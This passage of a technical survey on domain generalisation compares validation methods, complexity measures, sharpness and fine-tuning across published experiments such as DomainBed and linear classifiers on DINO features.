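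Ordinary Rademacher complexity predicts the same trend. At the initial centres, representations have length at most $3+R$, so for linear classifiers with weight norm $B$, the upper bound on the complexity falls from $8B/\sqrt m$ at radius 5 to $4B/\sqrt m$ at radius 1. Changing the dimension would better distinguish the two explanations, because on a single unit sphere, going from 5 to 10 dimensions raises $K$ from 3 to 8 but leaves the bound for linear classifiers unchanged. The experiments varied the dimension only between collections, along with everything else.

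The other set of experiments varied the number of training domains, using one, two, three or six. The six were the three original domains and three blends of them made with MixStyle. Each network trained for 50 epochs, and the reported error is the average over the last five. The gap generally shrank as the number of domains grew. The results fluctuated when Photo was the target, and the number of domains made less difference when the target was Clipart, from Office-Home. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the training domains cover Clipart's style poorly.

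Any bound with a penalty that falls with $n$ fits this trend, so the trend is not evidence for curvature in particular. The number of images also grew with the number of domains. When Sketch is the PACS target, training on Photo alone uses 1,670 images, and training on all three remaining domains uses 6,062. Going from three domains to six adds no original images, but the blends are not new draws from the environment, so $n$ is still 3 in the theorem.

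## Controlled experiments with linear classifiers

Wang and colleagues could not vary the curvature without also changing how well the network fitted its training data. In 2022, Li and colleagues had avoided this kind of difficulty by running images through a fixed network, training only linear classifiers on its output, and varying a single number that controls their complexity. This is the cleanest available test of the prediction that the best model for new domains is simpler than the best model for familiar ones.

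### A single control for complexity

The fixed network was DINO, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. Li and colleagues used a larger version (ViT-B8) and a smaller one (ViT-S8) on PACS, Office-Home and three other image collections. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras at four locations, and SVIRO has images of car interiors, with each of ten car models as a domain. A sixth dataset, RotatedMNIST, has handwritten digits, with each of six rotation angles as a domain. For this dataset, the classifier worked on raw pixels.

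The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which chooses the weight vector $w$ that minimises

$$\frac{C}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{mn}\ell(w\cdot x_i,y_i)+\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures fit and the second penalises long weight vectors. A larger $C$ favours fit over regularisation. Since the loss $\ell$ is 1 when the output is 0, the objective equals $C$ at $w=0$. Its minimum is therefore at most $C$, so the minimising $w$ satisfies $\lVert w\rVert\le\sqrt C$. The experiments used 21 values of $C$, from $2^{-10}$ to $2^{10}$, so this bound ranged from $1/32$ to 32.

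In a deep network, complexity depends on the architecture, learning rate, weight decay and stopping time, among other things. Two runs with identical settings can also end with different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. The support vector machine has only one minimum, so the starting point and stopping time don't matter once training has converged. Training is also fast enough to try every value of $C$. Because the features do not depend on the training data, the hypothesis class is fixed in advance, as the theorem requires.

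### The best setting for new domains

Li and colleagues measured two accuracy curves for each dataset. For the first, they trained on all the domains and tested on other images from the same domains. For the second, they trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. They kept the training and test set sizes the same, and averaged over five random splits of the data and every choice of held-out domain.

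Both curves rose and then fell as $C$ grew, the usual pattern of underfitting followed by overfitting. On all six datasets, the best $C$ was lower for held-out domains than for seen ones.

The two inequalities used earlier to compare the minima of the bounds imply that the actual extra loss on new domains was smaller at the stronger of the two best settings.

The comparison is flawed because the classifiers for seen domains had to handle one more domain than those for new domains, and may have needed longer weight vectors for that reason alone.

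Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the worst held-out domain and found that the best $C$ for that domain was very similar to the best $C$ for the average. This is not very surprising on PACS, where sketches are the worst domain by more than 20 percentage points. The worst-domain curve is therefore essentially the curve for sketches, which already makes up a quarter of the average.

### Choosing C without the test domain

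Finding the best $C$ from these curves requires labels from the test domain. Without those labels, a practitioner has to choose $C$ using the training domains, and there are two common ways to do so.

Instance-wise validation sets aside some examples from every training domain and picks the $C$ with the highest accuracy on them. Domain-wise validation sets aside one whole training domain, trains on the others, and measures accuracy on the one set aside. It repeats this for each training domain, picks the $C$ with the highest average accuracy, and retrains on all the training domains. For example, if sketches are the PACS test domain, one round trains on photos and paintings and validates on cartoons.

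Li and colleagues argued for domain-wise validation because it imitates the actual task, whereas accuracy on familiar domains overstates accuracy on new ones. They compared the two validation methods on the same features. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on the held-out test domains and the geometric mean of the chosen values of $C$.

| Dataset and features | Accuracy, domain-wise | Accuracy, instance-wise | Typical $C$, domain-wise | Typical $C$, instance-wise |
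|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST, pixels | 71.6 | 71.2 | 144 | 912 |
| PACS, ViT-B8 | 74.3 | 70.6 | 0.18 | 4.8 |
| VLCS, ViT-B8 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Office-Home, ViT-B8 | 73.6 | 73.1 | 0.84 | 2.8 |
| SVIRO, ViT-B8 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 128 |
| Terra Incognita, ViT-B8 | 45.4 | 38.8 | 0.84 | 215 |
| PACS, ViT-S8 | 73.0 | 71.6 | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| VLCS, ViT-S8 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
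| Office-Home, ViT-S8 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| SVIRO, ViT-S8 | 94.5 | 91.3 | 0.31 | 294 |
| Terra Incognita, ViT-S8 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 1.0 | 128 |

Domain-wise validation led to stronger regularisation in all 11 comparisons and to higher accuracy in 8. Its largest gain was 6.6 points, and in the other three comparisons it lost at most 0.2. The 11 comparisons are not independent, since most datasets appear twice.

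The results for single test domains are more mixed. Domain-wise validation was better in 31 of the 58 combinations of features and held-out domain, worse in 22 and equal in 5. Its advantage comes from the size of the differences. The largest gain was 15.0 points, at one camera location, and the largest loss was 3.7 points, on one car model.

With the smaller network on PACS, for instance, domain-wise validation did slightly worse on paintings, cartoons and sketches. Its average accuracy was higher only because it reached 94.8 per cent on photographs, compared with 85.8 per cent without it. With the same network on SVIRO, it did better on five car models and worse on five, but three of the gains were 9 points or more. In these experiments, weak regularisation was often harmless but occasionally reduced accuracy a lot.

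### The opposite result with deep networks

Two years earlier, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached the opposite conclusion about validation (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They built DomainBed to compare domain generalisation methods under equal conditions, because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that stay fixed during training). The first release covered nine algorithms, seven datasets and three selection methods, and the full comparison required training 45,900 networks.

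The best-known result in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper is that none of the eight purpose-built algorithms beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point, whatever the selection method. Their version of ERM also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, with 85.7 per cent on PACS against 84.5. They suspected that a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, and noted that competing methods might also improve with the same techniques.

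ERM did better with instance-wise than with domain-wise validation, averaging 67.0 per cent against 63.8:

| Dataset | Instance-wise | Domain-wise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 17.8 |
| RotatedMNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 0.0 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 0.6 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 2.4 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 0.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 1.0 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 0.4 |
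| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 3.2 |
| Average without ColoredMNIST | 69.5 | 68.7 | 0.8 |

The coloured-digit dataset, ColoredMNIST, contributes 17.8 of the 22.4 points in the difference column, or about 80 per cent. Colour agrees with the label 90, 80 and 10 per cent of the time in its three domains, the same rates as in the IRM example. In the last domain, where the correlation is reversed, a classifier that relies on colour "generalizes catastrophically" (*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, 2022).

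The small number of domains probably explains why domain-wise validation did so badly. One of the three domains is held out for testing, so each validation network trains on only one of the remaining two. Suppose those two are the 80 per cent domain and the reversed one. A network that trains on the 80 per cent domain learns to use colour and is then right only about 10 per cent of the time in the reversed domain, while a network that has learned nothing is right half the time. Domain-wise validation therefore favours hyperparameters under which the network learns little. When a network trains on both domains together, the colour signals nearly cancel and it can learn the digits' shapes, so instance-wise validation favours hyperparameters under which it does.

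Most of the gap comes from ColoredMNIST, but without that dataset all nine algorithms still averaged 0.2 to 2.5 points higher with instance-wise validation. On PACS, domain-wise validation lowered ERM's accuracy by 2.4 points with deep networks but raised it by 3.7 points with linear classifiers on the larger DINO features.

Li and colleagues attribute DomainBed's result to noisy tuning. DomainBed tried 20 random sets of hyperparameters and repeated the study three times, which they consider far too little to tune deep networks reliably. They call their own result "decisive", and it is strong evidence for linear classifiers on fixed features, but they did not show that better tuning would reverse DomainBed's result for deep networks. Noise alone would not favour one method over the other unless it affected domain-wise validation more, though there are good reasons to think it does.

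### The price of holding out a whole domain

When a dataset has four domains and one is held out for testing, domain-wise validation uses only three scores. On Terra Incognita with the larger network, switching from the instance-wise to the domain-wise choice of $C$ changed accuracy at the four locations by $-2.8$, 6.6, 15.0 and 7.5 points. The average gain is 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 7.3. If validation domains vary as much, the average over three of them has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so even a gain this large would be only about 1.6 standard errors above zero.

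Instance-wise validation can average over thousands of images, so its sampling error is much smaller, but it measures accuracy on the training domains rather than on unseen ones. Domain-wise validation is noisier but measures nearly the right quantity. Accuracy changes smoothly with a single hyperparameter such as $C$, so noise may shift the choice by only a step or two. With 20 random combinations of several hyperparameters, the best score is more likely to be due to luck.

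Domain-wise validation is also biased, because each validation classifier trains on one domain fewer than the final classifier. Li and colleagues call its estimate of the transfer risk unbiased, but with three training domains this is true only for classifiers trained on two, and only if the domains are independent draws from the environment. The domain-level penalty in the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so it is 22 per cent larger for two domains than for three. If actual losses behave similarly, domain-wise validation will favour somewhat stronger regularisation than the final classifier needs.

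This bias may have contributed to the smaller values of $C$ in the table, but it's unlikely to explain the largest differences. SVIRO has nine training domains, and going from nine to eight raises the penalty by only 6 per cent, yet the two validation methods led to values of $C$ that differed by a factor of more than 100.

The estimate for the chosen $C$ is also slightly optimistic, because it is the highest of 21 noisy scores. A fair estimate of the final classifier's accuracy requires another domain that was not used to choose $C$.

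### Later tests of domain-wise selection

*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested the idea by training the last block of a pretrained ResNet-18 and a new classifier for 200 steps, while keeping the rest of the network fixed. It compared 64 combinations of six hyperparameters for each test domain.

Zaveri measured the test accuracy of all 64 candidates on VLCS and Office-Home, which shows how far each selection method's choice fell short of the best candidate. The average shortfall was 0.9 points for instance-wise validation and 2.1 for domain-wise validation. Domain-wise scores had the higher rank correlation with test accuracy on Office-Home (0.98 against 0.94), but instance-wise scores had the higher one on VLCS (0.81 against 0.67). This correlation covers all 64 candidates, so it can be high even when a method picks the wrong one from the top few.

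Zaveri then designed a combined rule that keeps the 16 candidates with the best instance-wise scores and picks the one with the highest average domain-wise accuracy minus its standard deviation across domains. After fixing this rule, Zaveri tried it on Terra Incognita and SVIRO, where domain-wise validation had helped linear classifiers. Accuracy was on average 0.1 points higher than with plain instance-wise validation, with a 95 per cent interval from $-0.7$ to 1.0. The rule did better on 5 of the 14 test domains and worse on 9. In 11 of the 14, which candidate was better depended on the random seed of the final training run.

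This doesn't contradict the linear experiments, because the combined rule is not pure domain-wise validation and the classifiers are different. There may also have been less overfitting to prevent, since stopping a network after 200 steps already limits its complexity. For linear classifiers on these two datasets, instance-wise validation selected a $C$ of 128 or more, which allows very long weight vectors. Still, the study provides no evidence that domain-wise scores reliably improve the tuning of networks.

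Instance-wise validation may do well partly because of the benchmarks. Across many models, higher accuracy on familiar domains tends to go with higher accuracy on new ones, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that datasets with this pattern lack the harmful shifts they are meant to test, in which a misleading cue stops working. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, showed that the pattern can also arise from pooling dissimilar test examples. Success on such benchmarks is then weak evidence that instance-wise validation would work when a cue is reversed. But domain-wise validation is not a safe alternative, since it did worst on ColoredMNIST, which has a reversed cue.

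Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* that no rule for selecting checkpoints (versions of a network saved during training) can be best for every possible test domain if it uses only the training domains. Suppose two checkpoints give different labels to some input. One possible test domain consists of that input with the first label, and another of that input with the second. The rule has to choose without seeing either domain, so it picks a checkpoint that is wrong in at least one of them.

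The proof does not exclude rules that help under more ordinary shifts. Liu and colleagues keep the checkpoints whose instance-wise accuracy is within 0.5 points of the best, and choose among them by the quality of their predicted probabilities. In 360 training runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, this slightly improved the probabilities on new domains. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. The accuracy filter is essential, because selection by calibration error alone picked the untrained network in about 95 per cent of the Office-Home runs.

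### What the benchmark scores measure

All these comparisons depend on the test domain being new to the model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) that the DomainBed protocol can leak information about the test domain in two ways.

Most networks in these studies are pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yu and colleagues compared training only the last layer, which relies on the pretrained features, with training the whole network. On PACS photographs, training only the last layer scored 97.7 per cent and training the whole network scored 97.4. On sketches, the scores were 45.9 and 77.1. A high score on photographs can thus mostly reflect features learned in pretraining. When the networks were instead pretrained on unlabelled images, through self-supervised learning, training the whole network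 was clearly better on Office-Home for every method they tried.

The other leak comes from tuning hyperparameters on the test domain. When Yu and colleagues chose hyperparameters by test accuracy, they gained 1.26 points over instance-wise validation on three NICO++ domains. The gain fell to 0.72 points when they had to use the same hyperparameters for all three domains. They therefore recommend testing each trained model on several domains and starting from self-supervised or random weights.

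Their changes to the protocol altered the ranking of ten algorithms. With a self-supervised ResNet-50, RSC, which uses a technique similar to dropout, rose from seventh to second, and Fishr fell from third to eighth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, came first under both protocols.

The linear experiments partly meet these recommendations. DINO's pretraining used no labels, but it did use photographs, which may help explain why the larger version's features gave 97.1 per cent accuracy on PACS photographs and 44.6 per cent on sketches. Both validation methods used the same features, so any leak should affect the level of accuracy more than the comparison between the two methods. However, Li and colleagues chose a separate $C$ for each held-out domain.

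That practice remains common. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes tuning separately for each test domain as part of the standard protocol, and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still selects checkpoints by instance-wise validation. Researchers also disagree about whether tuning should use the test domain at all. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed this only as an "oracle" comparison, which raised ERM's average to 68.9 per cent, and did not consider it a valid benchmark. *Moment Alignment* (2025) calls such tuning more realistic, because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little target data.

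The accuracies from 2020 and 2022 are now out of date. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) reports that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, reaches 97.0 per cent on PACS, including 91.6 on sketches, without training on PACS. On Office-Home, where ERM reached 67.5 in DomainBed, *SHED* (2026) reports 87.7 for a method built on CLIP. The same paper reports only 33.4 on Terra Incognita for CLIP without further training. Sketches are hardly an unseen domain for a model pretrained as broadly as CLIP, so a high PACS score no longer shows that a method can generalise from three domains to a fourth.

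## Measuring complexity in neural networks

No single parameter controls a neural network's complexity the way $C$ controls a support vector machine's. Li and colleagues therefore trained networks with several published methods, measured each network's complexity, and compared it with the network's accuracy on unseen domains. They hoped to explain why domain generalisation methods had performed erratically in DomainBed.

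Li and colleagues chose small networks so that they could measure complexity accurately. A frozen ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, turned each image into a list of features, and a two-layer network learned to classify the images from these features. They trained the two-layer network with ERM and seven other methods. CORAL and MMD push the features of different domains towards the same distribution, while IRM and VREx favour predictors that behave alike in every training domain. Mixup blends training examples, RSC resembles dropout, and SD penalises large outputs. They ran each method with five random choices of hyperparameters. In a separate run of plain ERM, they saved the network every 300 steps up to step 15,000.

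### The formula

A two-layer network computes $f(x)=V[Ux]_+$, where the matrix $U$ holds the weights into the hidden units, $V$ holds the weights out of them, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers by zero. Training starts from random weights $U^0$. The complexity measure is

$$K=\lVert V\rVert_F\,\big(\lVert U-U^0\rVert_F+\lVert U^0\rVert_2\big).$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the spectral norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. $K$ is therefore large if the output weights are large and the hidden weights have moved far from their initial values.

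The measure comes from Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*. Their proof treats each hidden unit separately. A unit contributes little complexity if its outgoing weights are short or its incoming weights have hardly moved. Adding up the units gives a limit on the Rademacher complexity. For $c$ classes and $N$ inputs of length at most 1, it is

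$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_N(\ell_\gamma\circ F)\;\le\;\frac{2\sqrt{2c}+2}{\gamma\sqrt N}\,K.$$

The loss $\ell_\gamma$ is a ramp that reaches zero only when the output for the correct class exceeds every other output by a margin of at least $\gamma$. The class $F$ contains networks whose weights at each unit stay within fixed limits. Extending the bound to all networks at once adds a term of order $\sqrt{h/N}$ for $h$ hidden units, up to logarithmic factors, though Neyshabur and colleagues suspect that this term is an artefact of the proof.

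The formula is no more useful than its linear counterpart as a guarantee for new domains. With seven classes, as in PACS, the domain-level penalty is about $19K/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. Because $K$ limits the length of the output, the margin is at most $\sqrt2K$ and the training loss is at least $1-\sqrt2K/\gamma$. The penalty and training loss therefore add up to more than 1 for every such network unless there are at least about 180 training domains.

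Li and colleagues report only $K$, leaving out the factors that do not depend on the learned weights, but also the margin, which does. Multiplying $V$ by 10 multiplies $K$ by 10 but changes no prediction, since the largest output stays the largest. In the full bound, the margin would also grow tenfold and cancel the increase. SD, which penalises large outputs, could therefore lower $K$ by scaling down $V$, without making the network's decisions any simpler.

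### Does complexity explain the differences?

The special methods and the checkpoints of plain ERM spanned similar ranges of complexity (about 0.5 to 3) and accuracy (about 6 percentage points on PACS). Accuracy along the ERM run followed the usual pattern of underfitting and then overfitting. Since changing the training time alone could produce as much variation as changing the method, Li and colleagues concluded that complexity, "as controlled by whatever mechanism", is a key determinant of performance on new domains.

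Similar ranges of $K$ and accuracy across methods are weak evidence for a common cause. Suppose one method's accuracy rises from 70 to 76 per cent as $K$ goes from 0.5 to 3, while another's falls from 76 to 70. Both methods span the same ranges, but no single curve relates complexity to accuracy. A stronger test would be whether accuracy still differs between methods when networks have the same $K$. Five settings per method give too few networks for that comparison.

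The checkpoints also confound complexity with training loss. Early in training, $K$ is small and the network has not yet learned the task. Accuracy then rises with $K$, but this may be only because the network fits the training data better. The theory predicts the effect of changing complexity at a fixed training loss, which a single training run cannot isolate. The curvature experiments of 2026 had the same problem. The 2024 version of the paper, by Gouk and colleagues, does not include these measurements.

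Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of a milder kind of shift in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. They trained three kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested them on corrupted versions of the test images. They calculated many candidate measures from the original data and checked which predicted the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted images. They compared networks that differed in only one hyperparameter to avoid mixing several causes.

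Measures built from weight norms and margins gave mixed results, and reliability also depended on which training setting differed between networks. In one architecture, many measures ranked networks with different learning rates about as well as chance, but did better when only weight decay differed. Networks with random settings, like those in the 2022 study, differ in both.

Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to choose a network, after discarding those with a training loss above 0.01, which keeps the fit to the training data nearly constant. Two measures did particularly well on a scale where 0 is the best available choice and 1 the worst. A form of sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, scored 0.132, and the sensitivity of the loss to small changes in the input scored 0.135. Accuracy on ordinary validation images scored 0.178, and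 random choice scored 0.394. The intervals for the first three overlap, and the scores concern the size of the gap, not accuracy.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about comparisons across methods. It finds that the norm of the weights can lose its explanatory power in a pool of networks with different architectures, optimisers or datasets. The norm of the function the network computes was more stable.

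### Twelve thousand networks trained with ERM

*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) is the largest study of measures that predict performance in new domains. It trained about 12,000 networks on RotatedMNIST, VLCS and PACS, all with ERM, using 100 random hyperparameter settings for each choice of training domains.

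They first tested a classical bound from domain adaptation, the related problem in which the learner also has unlabelled data from the target. The bound limits target error by the sum of three terms:

- the error on the training domains,
- a divergence, which is large if a classifier can easily tell training features from target features,
- the lowest combined error that a single classifier could reach on both.

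The bound was loose mainly because the divergence was large. A single classifier could usually have performed well on both the training and target domains, even though their features were easy to tell apart. For example, colour may separate photographs from sketches perfectly, while a rule based on shape can label the objects in both correctly.

The third term requires target labels. Without it, the rank correlation between one version of the bound and the actual target error fell from 0.51 to 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Vedantam and colleagues then looked for better predictors of target error. The table gives each measure's average rank correlation with target error, both alone and combined with validation error on the training domains.

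| Measure | Alone | With validation error, one rule for all domains | With validation error, separate rule for each environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation error | 0.71 | – | – |
| Entropy of predictions on target images | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Fisher alignment | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity to the input | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Path norm | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
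| Sharpness | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Entropy is high when a network spreads its probabilities over many labels. Fisher alignment compares the weight changes that most affect the outputs on training inputs with those that most affect them on target inputs. Maximum mean discrepancy is a distance between the features of the training inputs and those of the target inputs. All three measures use unlabelled images from the target domain, and the values in the last column also require target labels to fit a separate rule for each environment. The measures are more useful for developing a future theory than for choosing a network in advance.

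Path norm is the most relevant measure for the complexity claim because, like $K$, it is based on norms. It combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. Alone, it correlated moderately with target error, but it added almost nothing to predictions that already used validation error. Vedantam and colleagues conclude that path norm mostly predicts performance on familiar domains. They did not measure $K$ itself, but this result counts against the idea that norms capture something specific about new domains.

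The better predictors were also unreliable on some datasets. Entropy predicted target error worse than validation error did on PACS and VLCS, and its overall lead came from RotatedMNIST. Input sensitivity had a correlation of 0.83 on RotatedMNIST but about zero on PACS and VLCS.

### Four ways to fail

A correlation with target error cannot show what went wrong in a particular network. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) divides the error on new domains into four parts by retraining only the last layer. The last column of the table gives the results of this method for a hypothetical classifier with a 20 per cent error on new hospitals.

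| Failure | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | Error on the training domains | 2 |
| Inseparable features | Extra error of the best last layer for the new domains alone | 6 |
| Misalignment | Extra error of the best last layer for old and new domains together, tested on the new ones | 3 |
| Wrong classifier | Extra error of the last layer that training actually produced | 9 |

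These parts need different fixes. If the features don't contain the information needed to recognise a tumour in new hospitals, changing the last layer won't help. If a good last layer exists but training found a worse one, the features can stay as they are.

Galstyan and colleagues found that methods failed in different ways on two datasets. On digits whose colours changed between domains, most methods made the features of the training domains indistinguishable from each other, but not from those of new domains. Misalignment and wrong classifiers caused most of the errors. One method penalises statistical dependence between features and domains. At the right strength, the penalty reduced the error on new domains to 9 per cent, but stronger penalties made the features collapse and raised the training error.

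The other dataset, Camelyon17, contains images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Inseparable features were the largest source of error in the better networks. During training, the features became more alike across hospitals but often less useful for new hospitals. Galstyan and colleagues therefore froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled images and trained only a last layer with ERM.

With weight decay of 0.01, this classifier had errors of 13.8 and 7.7 per cent on the two unseen hospitals. Without weight decay, the errors fell to 9.7 and 7.0 per cent. In the linear experiments, by contrast, stronger regularisation helped, even though the set-up was very similar. The results are compatible if a weight decay of 0.01 was already too strong. Even if the best level of complexity is lower for new domains than for familiar ones, it can still be higher than the level a given training recipe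 produces.

In a further test on the coloured digits, wider networks fitted the training data better, but their training and test features were easier to tell apart. Vedantam and colleagues found that such differences do not necessarily reduce accuracy, so this result does not show whether width was harmful.

### When the penalty costs too much fit

Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, attribute the disappointing record of domain generalization methods to increased training risk. Most of these methods add a penalty to the training loss. If the penalty raises the training risk by more than it narrows the gap between the risks on training and new domains, the predictor does worse on new domains.

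Earlier results on WILDS fit this account. CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM on seven of nine problems, but ERM performed better on new data on seven of nine. Sener and Koltun proposed minimising the penalty only among solutions that also minimise the training loss. In practice, training step $t$ may differ from the ERM step by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, so the penalty has some influence early on and training ends close to ERM.

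The table shows four of their seven comparisons. Higher scores are better, and "constrained" means CORAL with the new training procedure.

| Problem | Familiar data: CORAL | Constrained | ERM | New data: CORAL | Constrained | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 18.4 | 28.3 | 27.8 | 17.9 | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Python code | 70.6 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Satellite images | 55.0 | 56.0 | 58.3 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
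| Camelyon17 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 59.5 | 75.2 | 70.3 |

The molecule data illustrate the argument best. CORAL and ERM had almost the same gap between familiar and new data, about half a point, but CORAL scored more than 9 points lower on both. The constraint recovered most of this loss. On Camelyon17, by contrast, CORAL already did well on familiar hospitals. The constraint raised its score on the new hospital by 16 points, the largest gain in the study, but barely changed its score on familiar hospitals, so better fit cannot explain the gain.

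Constrained CORAL beat ordinary CORAL on all seven problems and ERM on five. Sener and Koltun count six wins over ERM, but in their table ERM is ahead by 0.1 points on Amazon reviews. They also acknowledge that the constraint is unsuitable when the best fit relies on a cue that fails elsewhere, such as the background in the cow and camel example. In that case, a predictor has to give up some training accuracy to do well on new domains.

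This account and that of Li and colleagues are both compatible with accuracy first rising and then falling as complexity increases, but they differ on where existing methods lie on that curve. A stronger penalty on complexity will hurt a method that already underfits, but may help one that overfits. We can't tell which case applies from a measurement of complexity alone.

### More parameters without more complexity

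So far, complexity has meant the size of the weights. In everyday use, a complex network is one with many parameters, but a network with many parameters can have small weights.

Suppose we replace each hidden unit in a two-layer network with 100 copies and divide all weights into and out of each copy by 10. For simplicity, we ignore the network's starting weights. Each copy contributes a hundredth of the original unit's output, so the network computes the same function. It has 100 times as many weights, but the sum of their squares in each layer stays the same, and so does $K$.

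When Neyshabur and colleagues widened two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, test error kept falling. Each hidden unit moved less from its starting weights and had less influence on the output. The total distance $\lVert U-U^0\rVert_F$ between the trained hidden-layer weights $U$ and their starting values $U^0$ also shrank. A complexity measure based on this distance therefore fell with width, as test error did, whereas the norm of $U$ itself eventually grew because a wider network starts with more random weights.

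*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) notes that bounds based on parameter count cannot explain why error falls as hidden units are added, since adding units increases the count. Networks with more parameters than examples can fit random labels perfectly, so such bounds are of little use for them.

Linear regression has a simpler version of the same effect. If many weight vectors fit the data exactly, one can choose the shortest. Adding a feature never makes the shortest solution longer, because the new weight can always be zero. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes conditions on the data under which the shortest exact fit predicts almost as well as possible, a phenomenon called benign overfitting. The classical conditions apply to new examples from the same distribution. A predictor may store the noise in its training labels along directions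 in which inputs hardly vary, where it has little effect on predictions. The stored noise can cause errors in a new domain where inputs vary much more along these directions.

### Flat minima and weight averaging

Sharpness is another measure of complexity. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely affect the training loss. Weights written with few digits therefore still give a good predictor, so the solution is simple in that it has a short description, as *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) explains. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes proofs that flat minima have small weights in particular models, so norm-based bounds apply to them.

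Simple definitions of flatness are flawed, however, because two sets of weights that compute the same function can be at minima of different sharpness. For example, multiplying the weights into the hidden layer by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but makes the loss ten times as sensitive to a small change in the outgoing weights.

Several methods look for flat minima on purpose. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low even after a small harmful change to the weights. SWAD, which ranked first in the comparisons by Yu and colleagues, seeks flat minima by averaging weights. Later methods build on both:

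- *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025) combines SAM with a curriculum based on the difficulty of examples, and reports better average accuracy over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita.
- *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025) gets better results by adding weight averaging to a method that seeks a balance between the training domains.
- *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports both higher accuracy and flatter minima than methods that aim for flatness directly.

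These studies compare whole methods, which differ in more than flatness, so flatness alone may not explain their results. Two studies that measured sharpness directly disagree. Sharpness was among the best measures for choosing networks under image corruptions, but in the study of 12,000 networks its correlation with target error was only 0.12, and it did not improve predictions based on validation error. The two studies differ in the kind of shift, the definition of sharpness and whether they predict the gap or the error, so it is unclear why their results conflict.

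### Large pretrained models

For a pretrained model, the natural starting point $U^0$ is the pretrained weights. The theorem for two-layer networks allows this because it holds for any $U^0$ chosen without looking at the training sample. A very large model can then count as simple if fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) moves its weights only a short distance from $U^0$.

LoRA, a common form of partial fine-tuning, restricts this movement. It freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, this leaves about 66,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that models trained with LoRA stay closer to their pretrained behaviour and forget less than fully fine-tuned models, but fit the new data less closely.

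Training fewer parameters does not always mean a smaller change to the weights. *Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri–Rao Product* (2025) fine-tuned part of CLIP's image network and tested it on shifted images. Its method, KRAdapter, generalised better than other forms of partial fine-tuning. KRAdapter's corrections were the simplest of these methods when measured by norm, but the most complex when measured by effective rank, because they spread over more directions. Ordinary fine-tuning, which can move the weights in any direction, also produced a very small correction.

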